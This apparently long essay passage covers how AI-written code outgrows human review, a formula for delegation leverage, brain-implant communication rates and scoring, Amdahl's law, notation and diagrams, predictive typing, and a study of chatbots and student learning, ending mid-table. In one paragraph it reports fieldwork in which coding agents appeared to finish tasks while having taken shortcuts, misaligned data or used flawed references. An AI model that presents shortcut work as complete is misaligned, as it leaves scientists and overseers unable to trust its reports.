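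In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company that put no limit on its engineers' use of AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company's records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

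The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

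Percentages hide part of what happened, because the total was growing. For every 100 pull requests at the start, these figures imply roughly the following:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with comments grew about 1.7 times, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews per month before and after. People seem to have a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and most of the extra code received silent approvals or automated reviews. If the company had required a human comment on 39% of pull requests, and reviewers hadn't commented more than they did, its output could have grown only about 1.7 times instead of 3.1.

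So limited attention restricted how much of the code people examined closely, but it didn't stop the company from producing more. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month.

It isn't clear how much the company lost. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. Much of the earlier human review may have added little, or the harm may take longer to show, since these measures, as He and colleagues acknowledge, miss many defects and don't capture how hard the code will be to maintain.

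The counts of pull requests and reviews are direct measurements, but the share of the growth caused by AI tools is an estimate, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily. Comparing each developer with their own earlier output, and with colleagues in the same month, gives a gain of about 1.5 times per developer at the usage levels of April 2026. The company was unusually well suited to AI, so other companies would probably gain less.

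### More code, and harder code

A survey at a large multinational software company suggests that the code was also becoming harder to check. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590. Among those who could compare the present with the time before AI-written code, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. Subtly incorrect code had increased according to 40% and decreased according to 26%. Code authors were more often unable to explain their own changes according to 49%, and less often according to 26%.

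One interviewee described an AI fix that solved the intended problem but would have broken the way almost everyone viewed their email. The team noticed only after merging it. Another interviewee said he used to review trusted colleagues' code less strictly, but now had to check everything as if an intern had written it. Reviewers therefore lose one of their main ways of saving time, since an author's track record is weak evidence of the quality of code the author hasn't read.

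Of the respondents, 82% had used AI to review code, and most thought it had made their reviews better and faster. Yet people who used it were no more likely to find the workload manageable, and they reported slightly more difficulty than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suspect that this is because overloaded reviewers turn to AI, rather than because AI overloads them. These are self-reports from the 9% of invited developers who answered, so they are better evidence of reviewers' experience than of code quality.

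Recorded review is also scarce in public code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular projects and found no recorded review for 61%, though maintainers may have read some of these without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. By the end of the period it studied, people other than the author had formally reviewed fewer than 30% of pull requests by contributors it calls "fleet operators", presumably those who run many agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before there was any detectable trace of AI agents in the projects, so these contributors' habits explain part of the gap.

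Often one person runs the agents and another checks their work. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most of the reviewers surveyed reported more pull requests and described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a source of pressure. Someone who starts ten agents and sends the results to a colleague may seem to have a fan-out of ten, because the formula leaves out the colleague's time.

Passi and Singh's fieldwork helps explain why a check can take so long. In a computational biology laboratory, they observed a team that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks, such as running an analysis or plotting a result. Agents sometimes appeared to finish a task when they had taken a shortcut, misaligned the data or used a flawed reference. The output alone didn't reveal this, so the scientists had to look through logs and intermediate steps. Passi and Singh conclude that people can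 intervene usefully only if they understand what the system can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. The study is qualitative and doesn't report error rates or checking times, but it identifies checking work that a count of approvals would miss.

### Will checking shrink to nothing?

Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, proposes a formula for the benefit of delegating a task:

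leverage = human work displaced ÷ (planning time + time spent on interruptions + review time)

Suppose an agent does a job that would take a person eight hours. The person spends 20 minutes explaining it, 10 minutes answering the agent's questions and 30 minutes reviewing the result. The leverage is 8 hours ÷ 1 hour = 8. If subtle errors raise the review to three hours, the leverage falls to about 2.3. Even if the person spent no time explaining the job or answering questions, it would reach only 2.7.

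Loosmore treats the time in the denominator mainly as time spent moving information. The agent needs a certain number of bits to do the job properly, and any the person leaves out of the instructions will come up later as questions or corrections. As the person and the agent build up shared memory, they need fewer bits, in the same way as two engineers who have worked together for years. In the limit, Loosmore has interruptions and review shrink to zero, so that only the new information in each task remains:

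maximum leverage = human work displaced × rate at which the person can convey information ÷ new information in the task

A person conveying 10 bits per second would need an hour to communicate the 36,000 bits of new information in a 40-hour job, which gives a maximum leverage of 40. At the 20 bits per second that Loosmore assumes for speech, the maximum would be 80. If the job recurs, the person does most of the planning only once, so the benefit per hour can be even higher.

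Loosmore has no data to test this model. Its prediction about review follows directly from the paper's assumption that automated checks and other agents will take over what people now do. The formula also assumes that every task succeeds, and the paper leaves failure as an open problem, although people review work mainly because it might have failed.

Reviewing fits this account badly because working out whether code is correct can take far longer than reading it. Loosmore also claims that a good dashboard can convey orders of magnitude more bits per second than prose. Zheng and Meister's figures give little support for this, since their rate for recognising objects is only slightly higher than their rate for reading. A dashboard may still save the reviewer a lot of time by showing only the number they need.

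Researchers could test the model's prediction that faster ways of giving instructions, such as dictation, should save more time in planning than in review, while clearer displays should do the opposite. Loosmore accepts that this part of the model would be wrong if both saved about the same proportion of time in each phase.

Whether review time can approach zero depends on how well machines check each other's work. The company that He and colleagues studied already uses automated review for 84% of its pull requests, but they note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate the automated reviewers.

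## Would a brain implant widen the channel?

Elon Musk thinks the bottleneck between people and machines is in the body. In 2018 he said that Neuralink, the brain-implant company he co-founded, existed to build a "high-bandwidth interface to the brain" so that people could be "symbiotic with AI". Zheng and Meister quote his reason: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." He has talked of needing megabits or even gigabits per second, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, a page on the fan site ElonX. An expert typist conveys about 10 bits per second, so even one megabit per second would be 100,000 times faster.

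A brain implant would help people keep up with AI only if the brain already produces much more than the fingers can convey. Conveying it must also take up a large share of the time people spend working with machines, since a faster link can't shorten the rest.

In 1993, Vinge had suggested that a slow link to the brain might work even if surgeons couldn't choose exactly which neurons to connect, because people could learn to use the ones they got. He thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. He wrote that simply putting a grid of fast receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it".

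### How an implant reads an attempted movement

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, or writes signals to it, without using muscles or sense organs. The most successful ones read the commands that the brain sends to muscles, including muscles that no longer respond. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, describe how three people moved a cursor this way:

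1. Surgeons place one or two arrays of 96 electrodes, each electrode 1 to 1.5 millimetres long, in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand and arm.
2. The equipment samples the voltage at every electrode 30,000 times per second. Software subtracts the average across the electrodes, which removes noise they all share.
3. When the voltage at an electrode crosses a threshold, the software counts a spike, the brief pulse a neuron produces when it fires.
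4. To calibrate the system, two of the three people watched a cursor move by itself and tried to move along with it. The third, who could still move her fingers, began by controlling it with a glove. The software learned how the spikes at each electrode varied with the direction of the real or attempted movement.
5. From then on, an algorithm called a Kalman filter combines the latest spikes with the cursor's recent motion to estimate where the person wants it to go. For two of the three people, another algorithm detected attempts to click.

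Suppose one electrode picks up 30 spikes per second when the person tries to move right and 10 when they try to move left. A count of 28 suggests they are trying to move right, but neurons' firing rates vary, and the count from this electrode may be about the same for up and down. The software therefore combines signals from many electrodes that respond most strongly to different directions. The person also watches the cursor and corrects its path, as they would with a mouse.

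Speech decoding follows the same principle with more help from software. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. He has 256 electrodes in the brain area that controls the speech muscles. As he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely words in a vocabulary of more than 125,000. If the neural signals don't distinguish "p" from "b", the model will rank "a cup of tea" above "a cub of tea". The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on his own from before the illness can read them out.

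Devices outside the skull avoid surgery but get much weaker signals. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou, 2026) reports a test in which 48 people without disabilities pointed at targets with a mouse and with a commercial headband. On a two-dimensional layout, the mouse reached 5.17 bits per second and the headband 0.43, even though the headband picks up eye movements and tension in the face as well as brain signals. The paper also reviews other non-invasive devices, which reached about 0.12 to 0.82 bits per second.

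### Scoring a cursor

Researchers usually score implants with a different test. The computer lights up one cell of a grid at random, and the person moves the cursor there and selects it. With N cells, the score is

bits per second = log2(N − 1) × (correct − incorrect selections) ÷ seconds

N has 1 subtracted because one cell stands for the delete key. Each mistake cancels a correct selection, since someone typing would have to spend another selection on deleting it. (If mistakes outnumber correct selections, the score is zero.) Neuralink's version of the test, called Webgrid, uses 30 × 30 = 900 cells. Someone who makes 55 correct and 5 incorrect selections in a minute has 50 net selections:

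log2 899 × 50 ÷ 60 ≈ 9.81 × 0.83 ≈ 8.2 bits/s

The mutual-information formula gives about 8.6 for the same minute if the mistakes are spread evenly over the grid, so the score is slightly conservative.

The three participants in Pandarinath and colleagues' study averaged 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second on a grid of 36 cells. Noland Arbaugh, the first person with a Neuralink implant, scored 4.61 in early 2024 and 9.51 by July, according to ElonX. Another participant passed 10 bits per second within his first week, according to a Neuralink announcement relayed in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

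Much of this increase came from greater precision in selecting smaller targets. A selection is worth 5.13 bits on the 36-cell grid and 9.81 on the 900-cell grid, so a score of 3.7 on the small grid takes 43 net selections per minute, and 9.51 on the large one takes 58. If Arbaugh used the standard large grid, his score was 2.6 times as high, but he made only about a third more selections per minute.

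By Neuralink's estimate, an ordinary mouse user scores 8 to 10 bits per second, about the same as its best participants, though one of its employees scored 17.1 with a mouse on a slightly larger grid. These scores can't be compared with the 5.17 that Pino and colleagues measured for the mouse, because they used a version of Fitts's formula, which counts how far the cursor travels relative to the size of the target. Two random cells on a 900-cell grid are about 15.6 cell widths apart on average. By Fitts's measure, that movement is worth roughly log2(15.6 + 1) ≈ 4.1 bits, less than half of what it counts for in the grid score. Arbaugh's 9.51 would then be about 3.9, below the 5.17 for the mouse.

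Both measures also test how well a person can aim at a target the computer has already picked. Writing with the cursor is much slower. The participant who scored 3.7 bits per second on the grid typed 39.2 correct characters per minute when copying sentences, or 0.65 bits per second at one bit per character. Having to think of the words slows typing further. Another participant typed 31.6 correct characters per minute when copying and 24.4 when answering questions in her own words.

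### Implants compared by words per minute

Text provides a common scale. Zheng and Meister's calculation for the typist assumes five characters per word and one bit per character, so dividing words per minute by 12 gives bits per second.

| Method | Reported | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant: cursor and on-screen keyboard | 2017 | 8 | 0.65 |
| Implant: attempted handwriting | 2021 | 18 | 1.5 |
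| Implant: attempted speech, 125,000-word vocabulary | 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Implant: attempted speech, 1,024-word vocabulary | 2023 | 78 | 6.5 |
| Implant: finger typing (Neuralink's own figure) | early 2026 | 40 | 3.3 |
| Implant: finger typing (BrainGate) | March 2026 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Implant: attempted speech in daily use at home | June 2026 | 56 | 4.7 |
| Smartphone typing | | 36 | 3.0 |
| Keyboard, average volunteer | | 51 | 4.3 |
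| Keyboard, expert | | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary conversation | | 160 | 13 |

The review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* gives the handwriting speed. Another review, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, gives the 2023 speech results, the smartphone speed and the conversation speed.

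The table leaves out errors, so the lower speeds of speech implants since 2023 may be misleading. The 2023 systems got roughly one word in four wrong. The decoder that Card and colleagues now use got 99.2% of words right when the man repeated sentences from a screen. In daily use, he judged 53% of his sentences to be exactly right, corrected another 13% himself and called 26% mostly correct.

The BrainGate result comes from a long-running research trial of implants. Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, decoded the finger movements that two people with paralysis attempted on an imagined QWERTY keyboard. The faster participant typed 110 characters per minute with 1.6% of words wrong, and the other typed 47 characters per minute, according to Nature Asia (2026). Neuralink's 40 words per minute is nearly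 twice the faster participant's speed, but it comes from a company announcement that gave no error rate.

Two of these results help show where the limit lies. The faster BrainGate typist began at 30 to 40 characters per minute and roughly tripled his speed with practice. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that the decoder's design stayed the same and its accuracy was stable. More training data may have helped him trust the decoder, but most of the improvement seems to have come from his own skill. The man with ALS sped up when he stopped trying to produce sound and only mouthed the words. In copying tests, his speed rose from 30.6 to 49.7 words per minute, while accuracy fell from over 99% to 96.5%. In his case the body had been holding him back, as Musk would expect, but even the higher speed is less than a third of that of ordinary conversation.

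Implants already benefit patients greatly. The man with ALS used his at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. He produced nearly two million words and kept a full-time job. About 5 bits per second were enough for this, so a patient needs far less than Vinge's 100. But nobody in the table writes or speaks through an implant faster than a healthy person can without one. Neuralink's stated goal for its speech trial is 140 words per minute, which is 11.7 bits per second and still slower than conversation.

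### Two hundred bits per second from a sheep

Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a much higher rate for the company's implant, more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds and more than 100 with a delay of 11. The company put the implant in the auditory cortex of sheep and played them sequences of tones. Software guessed the tones from the neural activity, and the company calculated the mutual information between the real tones and the guesses. In a demonstration with text, the company encoded each letter as a series of five tones, which the software turned back into a letter.

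All the information in the test came from a loudspeaker and passed through the sheep's ear and brain to the electrodes. The sheep didn't choose the tones or try to communicate anything. The test therefore measures how much the device can pick up when something outside the brain drives the neurons quickly. To reach the same rate, a person would have to generate 200 bits of choices every second, and nothing in the experiment suggests that anyone can. Paradromics describes the test as an engineering benchmark, like those for computer chips, and says it doesn't replace tests with users. But the company also says the result is 10 to 20 times higher than BrainGate's and Neuralink's, which came from people operating a computer.

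The benchmark is more useful as a test of delay. A decoder can improve its score by recording a long stretch of activity before guessing, but the user then has to wait. In the company's video game demonstration, a 200-millisecond delay made play clumsy and a 500-millisecond delay made it impossible.

An implant also needs to collect much more data than its user conveys. Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, compares it to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the number itself takes only a few dozen bits to send (at 8 bits per character, the figure Angle gives in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*). Neuralink's implant collects about 200 million bits per second from 1,024 electrodes and can transmit about one million per second by Bluetooth. Arbaugh scored 9.51 bits per second with only about 15% of the electrodes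 working, and those electrodes were still collecting some three million bits for every bit of his score.

Arbaugh's record also suggests that adding electrodes doesn't bring a proportional gain. His scores fell when some of the implant's threads pulled out of his brain, but rose past their old level after engineers changed the decoding. ElonX reports that the researchers who developed the grid score also expected each added electrode to contribute less than the one before.

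### Is there a faster stream to read?

Zheng and Meister call the belief behind Neuralink "the Musk illusion". The mind does one thing after another, but they think it feels as though it does many at once because a person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well.

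The results from implants are consistent with this prediction, but they don't test it well, because all the fast systems decode attempts to move the hand or mouth. A device that reads attempted speech can't produce words faster than the person tries to say them, even if the person is thinking much faster. To find a faster stream of information, researchers would have to decode plans or meanings before they become commands to muscles, and show that the person had intended each message.

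Jiang leaves open whether such a stream exists, but argues that finding it wouldn't be enough. A decoder might detect a word that someone is about to say, or one they are reading silently, considering or holding back. The person has to recognise and approve a word before it counts as part of their message. If a decoder produced ten candidate sentences every second, each ten words long, a user reading at the average speed of 238 words per minute would need about 25 seconds to check one second's output. If the user skipped the checking, the decoder would partly determine their message.

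Jiang also offers an evolutionary reason to doubt that thought is much faster than action. Mammal brains vary several thousandfold in volume, yet many of their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. One possible explanation is that muscles work at much the same speed in all mammals, and brains evolved to match that speed. A brain that planned actions thousands of times faster than its body could perform them would have gained little from the extra speed. This argument makes a very fast stream of intentions less likely, but it is only weak evidence against a stream two or three times faster than speech.

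The reply from Paradromics gives Musk little support. Angle accepts that people act at 10 to 50 bits per second, and says a telephone modem from 1959 could transmit everything a person wants to do. He thinks this overturns the idea that input and output hold people back. He defends fast implants because he wants them to restore experience and control as well as function.

Zheng and Meister suggested that a computer could describe the scene to a blind person, and that a paralysed person who can talk could steer a robotic exoskeleton by voice. They point out that after decades of work on retinal implants, every recipient is still legally blind. Angle agrees that a spoken description is probably more useful today, but says it can't replace seeing one's children's faces. He imagines a fairground game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a picture shows a cat and the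 right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision, which a robot could carry out on command, but the player would then miss all the fun.

This is a good reason to build better implants for people who have lost sight or movement. It doesn't show that implants would help a healthy person keep up with AI, since the robot and the player convey the same one bit.

Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* goes further and disputes Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second. It argues that a pianist who reads music, shapes the performance, listens and works the pedals must be processing far more than that. The brain as a whole does process far more, as Zheng and Meister also say. To contradict their estimate, Paradromics would have to count the distinguishable choices the pianist makes each second, which it hasn't done.

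Writing to the brain faces other obstacles. Jiang considers copying the ability to play the piano from one person to another. The pattern of brain activity would have to suit the second person's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, all of which differ from the first person's. Stimulation might help someone learn faster, but they would probably still have to practise.

### How much time would a faster link save?

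Suppose Musk is right and an implant could convey a person's thoughts instantly. The gain would still depend on how much of the person's time goes on conveying them. If conveying takes a share c of a task and the new link is s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − c) + c/s)

Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. As s grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − c), the same kind of ceiling that Licklider's clerical work set. If conveying takes 20% of the time a task takes, an infinitely fast link makes the person at most 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast.

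| Share of time spent conveying | Link twice as fast | Link ten times as fast | Infinitely fast link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

A programmer might spend ten minutes on each exchange with an AI agent, two typing instructions and eight reading the result and deciding what to do next. An implant that only made the typing instant would cut this to eight minutes. If the agent became ten times as fast, the programmer would still need those eight minutes, so the implant wouldn't let them keep up.

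The last row describes someone whose thoughts are ready long before they can express them, such as a paralysed person spelling words letter by letter. For them, a link ten times faster makes nearly everything they say almost seven times as fast. The same formula explains why an implant can transform a patient's life but add little to a healthy programmer's work.

The formula may overstate the time saved by removing typing, because people often think while they type. Musk could fairly reply that the formula also assumes the task stays the same. If giving an instruction took no effort, people might give many small ones that aren't worth typing now, and they might steer an agent as it works instead of waiting for it to finish. That could be valuable, but each instruction would still require a decision.

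Healthy people can also test part of Musk's idea without surgery. People speak on video calls at about 196 words per minute and type at an average of 51, so dictation could already convey words nearly four times as fast as typing. By the formula, dictation would cut the programmer's ten minutes to about eight and a half, and an implant could save at most about another half minute.

### From one brain to another

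A fast link between brains would be more ambitious, because it would have to read from one brain and write to another. The experiments so far have been extremely slow. In 2014 an international team sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from a person in India to people in France. The sender imagined moving a hand or a foot to represent each binary digit, and electrodes on the scalp detected which. In France, magnetic pulses to the back of the receiver's head produced a flash of light for one digit and no flash for the other. The link carried about two bits per minute, or 0.03 bits per second, which is roughly 400 times slower than conversation.

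*BrainNet* (2019), by Rajesh Rao and colleagues at the University of Washington, connected three people to play a simplified Tetris in which a falling block either needed turning or didn't. Two senders could see the whole screen, but the receiver, who controlled the block, couldn't see the row it had to fit into. Each sender advised whether to turn the block by looking at a "yes" light or a "no" light. The lights flickered at different rates, which produced different rhythms in the sender's scalp recordings. A magnetic pulse then made the receiver see a flash for "yes" and no flash for "no". After the receiver decided, the senders saw the result and could send a second round of advice.

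Five groups of three took part, and they made the right decision 81.25% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If both answers were equally likely and mistakes equally common for each, a decision that is right 81.25% of the time carries

1 + 0.8125 log2 0.8125 + 0.1875 log2 0.1875 ≈ 0.30 bits

Even if each decision had taken only ten seconds, the rate would have been 0.03 bits per second. The researchers also corrupted one sender's messages, and the receivers learned to rely more on the other sender. People can also learn whom to trust from spoken advice.

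In both experiments the receiver saw only a flash or no flash, and had to know beforehand what each one meant. No idea or image passed directly from one brain to the other. Electrodes inside the skull would be faster, but they wouldn't by themselves give two people a common code.

DJ Seo, Neuralink's president, has pointed to a much closer connection that occurs naturally, between the two halves of a brain. They communicate through 200 to 300 million fibres, roughly 200,000 to 300,000 times the number of electrodes in Neuralink's implant, and most people feel like one person and not two. The two halves also grew up connected and learned from the same experiences, whereas two adults would start with brains that had developed separately.

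## How can tools raise ability without a faster channel?

People have been making better use of their existing channel since they invented writing, though no implant has yet given a healthy person a faster one. They remember more of what they hear when it comes in familiar units. A good notation or diagram reduces mental work, and software that predicts what they want can turn a few sentences into a page.

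### Seventy-nine digits at one per second

In a digit-span test, an experimenter reads out random digits at one per second and the listener repeats them in order. The next list is one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. Most people settle at about seven digits. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports training a student who began at seven digits and reached 79 after more than 230 hours of practice.

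A random digit carries log2 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the student was hearing 3.32 bits per second on the first day and on the last. What changed was how much he could keep:

7 digits × 3.32 bits ≈ 23 bits

79 digits × 3.32 bits ≈ 262 bits

*A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) explains how he did it. He was a good long-distance runner and knew many running times, so he remembered 3492 as 3:49.2, close to the world record for the mile. If the digits didn't make a plausible time, he tried an age, so 893 became a man aged 89.3. Running times and ages made up 87% of his associations.

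Grouping alone couldn't have taken him to 79, because seven groups of four digits make only 28. He also planned how to divide each list beforehand, with groups inside clusters and clusters inside larger ones. When the experimenters gave him one group and asked for its neighbour, he took 4.4 seconds on average if both were in the same cluster and 10.0 if they weren't. Another volunteer turned digits into dates and times, so that 9365342 became 3:42 pm on 3 September 1965. But she never planned her groups in advance, and she levelled off at about 18 digits.

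The student's short-term memory itself doesn't seem to have grown. None of his associations covered more than five digits. When the experimenters switched to letters after three months of practice, his span fell back to about six.

One student is a small sample, but *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) reports that a second runner learned the same system and reached 68 digits. It also reviews similar effects in more useful skills. Chess masters can look at a position from a game for five to ten seconds and remember almost all of it, while novices remember three or four pieces. If the pieces are placed randomly, the masters do as badly as everyone else. In another experiment, the most experienced programmers remembered about 18 lines of a real program but only about 6 of a scrambled one. Better encoding can therefore multiply how much people remember, but only for material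 with patterns they have already learned.

### Paper, numerals and diagrams

People can also leave part of a problem outside their heads. Nielsen (2015) gives the example of 427 × 784, which is hard for an unaided person and easy with pencil and paper:

427 × 4 = 1,708

427 × 80 = 34,160

427 × 700 = 298,900

total = 334,768

The paper stores each line until the final addition, so the person only has to think about one pair of digits and a carried digit at a time. The numerals help too. Since a digit's position gives its size, the same small multiplication table works in every column, which isn't true of CDXXVII × DCCLXXXIV. Engelbart used the same contrast between Arabic and Roman numerals to argue that some ways of writing an idea down suit human minds much better than others. (It doesn't follow that Europe changed numerals for this reason. According to *Learning and understanding numeral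 systems*, the exact reasons are still largely unknown.)

Aenugu argues that mathematicians often invent notation because the old methods are too tedious for human minds. John Napier complained in 1614 about the tedium and errors of long multiplication, and his logarithms replaced it with addition. To multiply 427 by 784, you add their logarithms, about 2.6304 and 2.8943, and use a table to convert the sum, 5.5247, back to roughly 334,700.

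Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, explained where such savings come from. They call two representations informationally equivalent if each can be reconstructed from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent only if people can draw the same conclusions from both as quickly and easily. A diagram can therefore make a problem much easier even if it contains no more information than a paragraph.

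In Larkin and Simon's example, two weights hang from ropes that run over three pulleys, and the solver has to find the ratio of the weights that balances them. The solution takes seven short steps, each using one or two known forces to find the next. A solver working from a list of sentences must keep searching for the line that mentions the right rope. Larkin and Simon counted 138 items to check, 31 of them in the last step, where the solver must check that no third rope supports the second weight. In a diagram, the relevant ropes and pulleys are next to each other, so the solver can follow them from one weight to the other with very little searching.

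That count comes from a model of an ideal solver. Cheng (2004), in *Why Diagrams Are (Sometimes) Six Times Easier than Words*, gave the problem to people and found that diagrams made it up to six times easier than sentences. A table also organises information by position, but it was no better overall than sentences, and the advantage of diagrams didn't grow as the problem became more complex. So less searching can't be the whole explanation. Cheng suggests that the diagram also helped people see a route to the solution.

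A diagram is useful only to someone who has learned to infer things from it. Larkin and Simon think this may be why physics students won't draw diagrams, which their professors complain about.

Engelbart also showed the effect of a bad tool by tying a pencil to a brick and comparing writing with it to typing and ordinary handwriting. *getting rid of the brick* describes how people struggled to write even a single word, and some had to make their letters larger. The brick also slows the hand, so this doesn't test the effect of representation alone. Engelbart was more interested in the longer-term effect. If people had never had anything handier than a brick to write with, they would have written much less down and had fewer written symbols to think with.

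In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), Shan Carter and Nielsen extended this idea to interfaces that teach people new concepts. One example is a font design tool that uses a neural network trained on a large collection of fonts. The software finds a direction for "bold" by subtracting the average of the ordinary fonts from the average of the bold ones. The designer can then make a whole alphabet bolder with one control, combine this with other changes and see the effect on each letter. Carter and Nielsen hoped that users would absorb such concepts and think with them, as people do with graphs and numerals, rather than hand a problem to a machine and receive an answer. The essay includes examples and prototypes but no test of whether users became better designers.

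### Typing less by predicting more

Typing takes far more keystrokes than the information in the text requires. After "thank you very", almost everyone knows the next word is "much", but a typist still has to press four keys.

Ordinary typing takes 1.17 keystrokes per character, including corrections, according to a figure cited in *Efficient human-machine control with asymmetric marginal reliability input devices* (Williamson, Quek and colleagues, 2020). A five-letter word therefore takes nearly six keystrokes, though it carries only about 5 bits. If typists used 27 keys equally often, each keystroke could carry 4.75 bits, so a perfect code would need about one keystroke per word. Nobody could memorise such a code, but software can do the coding and show the user the options.

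Dasher, a program by David Ward and David MacKay, uses prediction to help people write faster. Letters drift across the screen in boxes, and the user writes by steering into them. A language model makes the boxes of likely letters larger, so predictable words take little precise steering. In *Fast Hands-Free Writing by Gaze Direction* (2002), Ward and MacKay reported that people steering with their eyes wrote up to 25 words per minute, compared with about 15 when they picked letters by eye on an on-screen keyboard.

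Williamson and colleagues used a similar method for people who can control only an unreliable switch, such as a simple brain-computer interface. A yes-or-no signal that is wrong a quarter of the time carries only about 0.19 bits. A delete button doesn't help much because it is wrong just as often. Their software keeps a probability for every option on the screen and rearranges the display after each signal so that the next one divides the remaining probability roughly in half. In simulations and a test with people, this achieved 50–70% of the theoretical maximum, and people could make reliable choices without a better switch.

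Prediction can also take more time than it saves, because people have to read the suggestions. Philip Quinn and Shumin Zhai tested word suggestions on phones in *A Cost-Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (2016). Suggestions reduced taps but tended to make people slower.

### What a 40-word prompt leaves out

A language model can predict whole documents as well as the next word. Suppose a tenant types this prompt, which is exactly 40 words long:

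"Write to my landlord. The boiler has been broken since Monday and we have two children. Ask him to repair it by Friday and to pay for the heaters we bought. Be polite but firm. Keep it under 300 words."

At the usual estimate of 5 bits per word, and assuming that the model produces a letter of 250 words:

prompt: 40 × 5 = 200 bits

letter: 250 × 5 = 1,250 bits

supplied by the model: at least 1,250 − 200 = 1,050 bits

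The tenant can't have determined more than 200 bits of the letter, because that is all they sent. The other 84% comes from what the model has learned about such letters and from any random choices it makes while writing. If the developer turns off the random choices, anyone with an identical copy of the model can recreate the letter from the 200-bit prompt. The model then works like an enormous codebook in which the tenant uses the prompt to look up the letter.

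An average typist needs 47 seconds to type the prompt and almost five minutes to type the whole letter. If the model answers at once, the tenant and the model together seem to write at about 27 bits per second, but the tenant still conveys only 4.3. As in Ashby's example of the plumber, a small human choice directs a much larger selection.

The saving holds as long as the tenant is happy with what the model fills in. The prompt doesn't mention the tenant's legal rights, for example, or whether to threaten to withhold rent, so the model will handle these the way similar letters usually do. The less typical the tenant's wishes are, the more they have to type. If the landlord had already sent a plumber on Tuesday, the model would have no record of it, and only the tenant could correct the letter. Reading the letter takes about a minute. Choosing the best of four drafts adds just 2 bits of information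 from the tenant and takes over four minutes of reading.

### Does the person learn anything?

The tenant now has a better letter but may not have become better at writing letters. Researchers can test whether a tool has made a person more able by taking it away and testing the person alone. The digit-span student would pass because he had memorized his code. Someone who multiplies on paper would mostly fail, though few people mind this as long as paper is easy to get. People can learn to use some tools in their heads. Skilled abacus users, for example, can calculate by imagining the beads.

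Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran this test with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic in mathematics, the students practised problems, and then they took an exam without any help. The researchers randomly chose which classes practised with only their notes and textbooks, which also had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and which had a version of GPT-4 set up as a tutor. With the textbook group's scores set to 100, the results were:

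| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Tutor version | 227 | about 100 |

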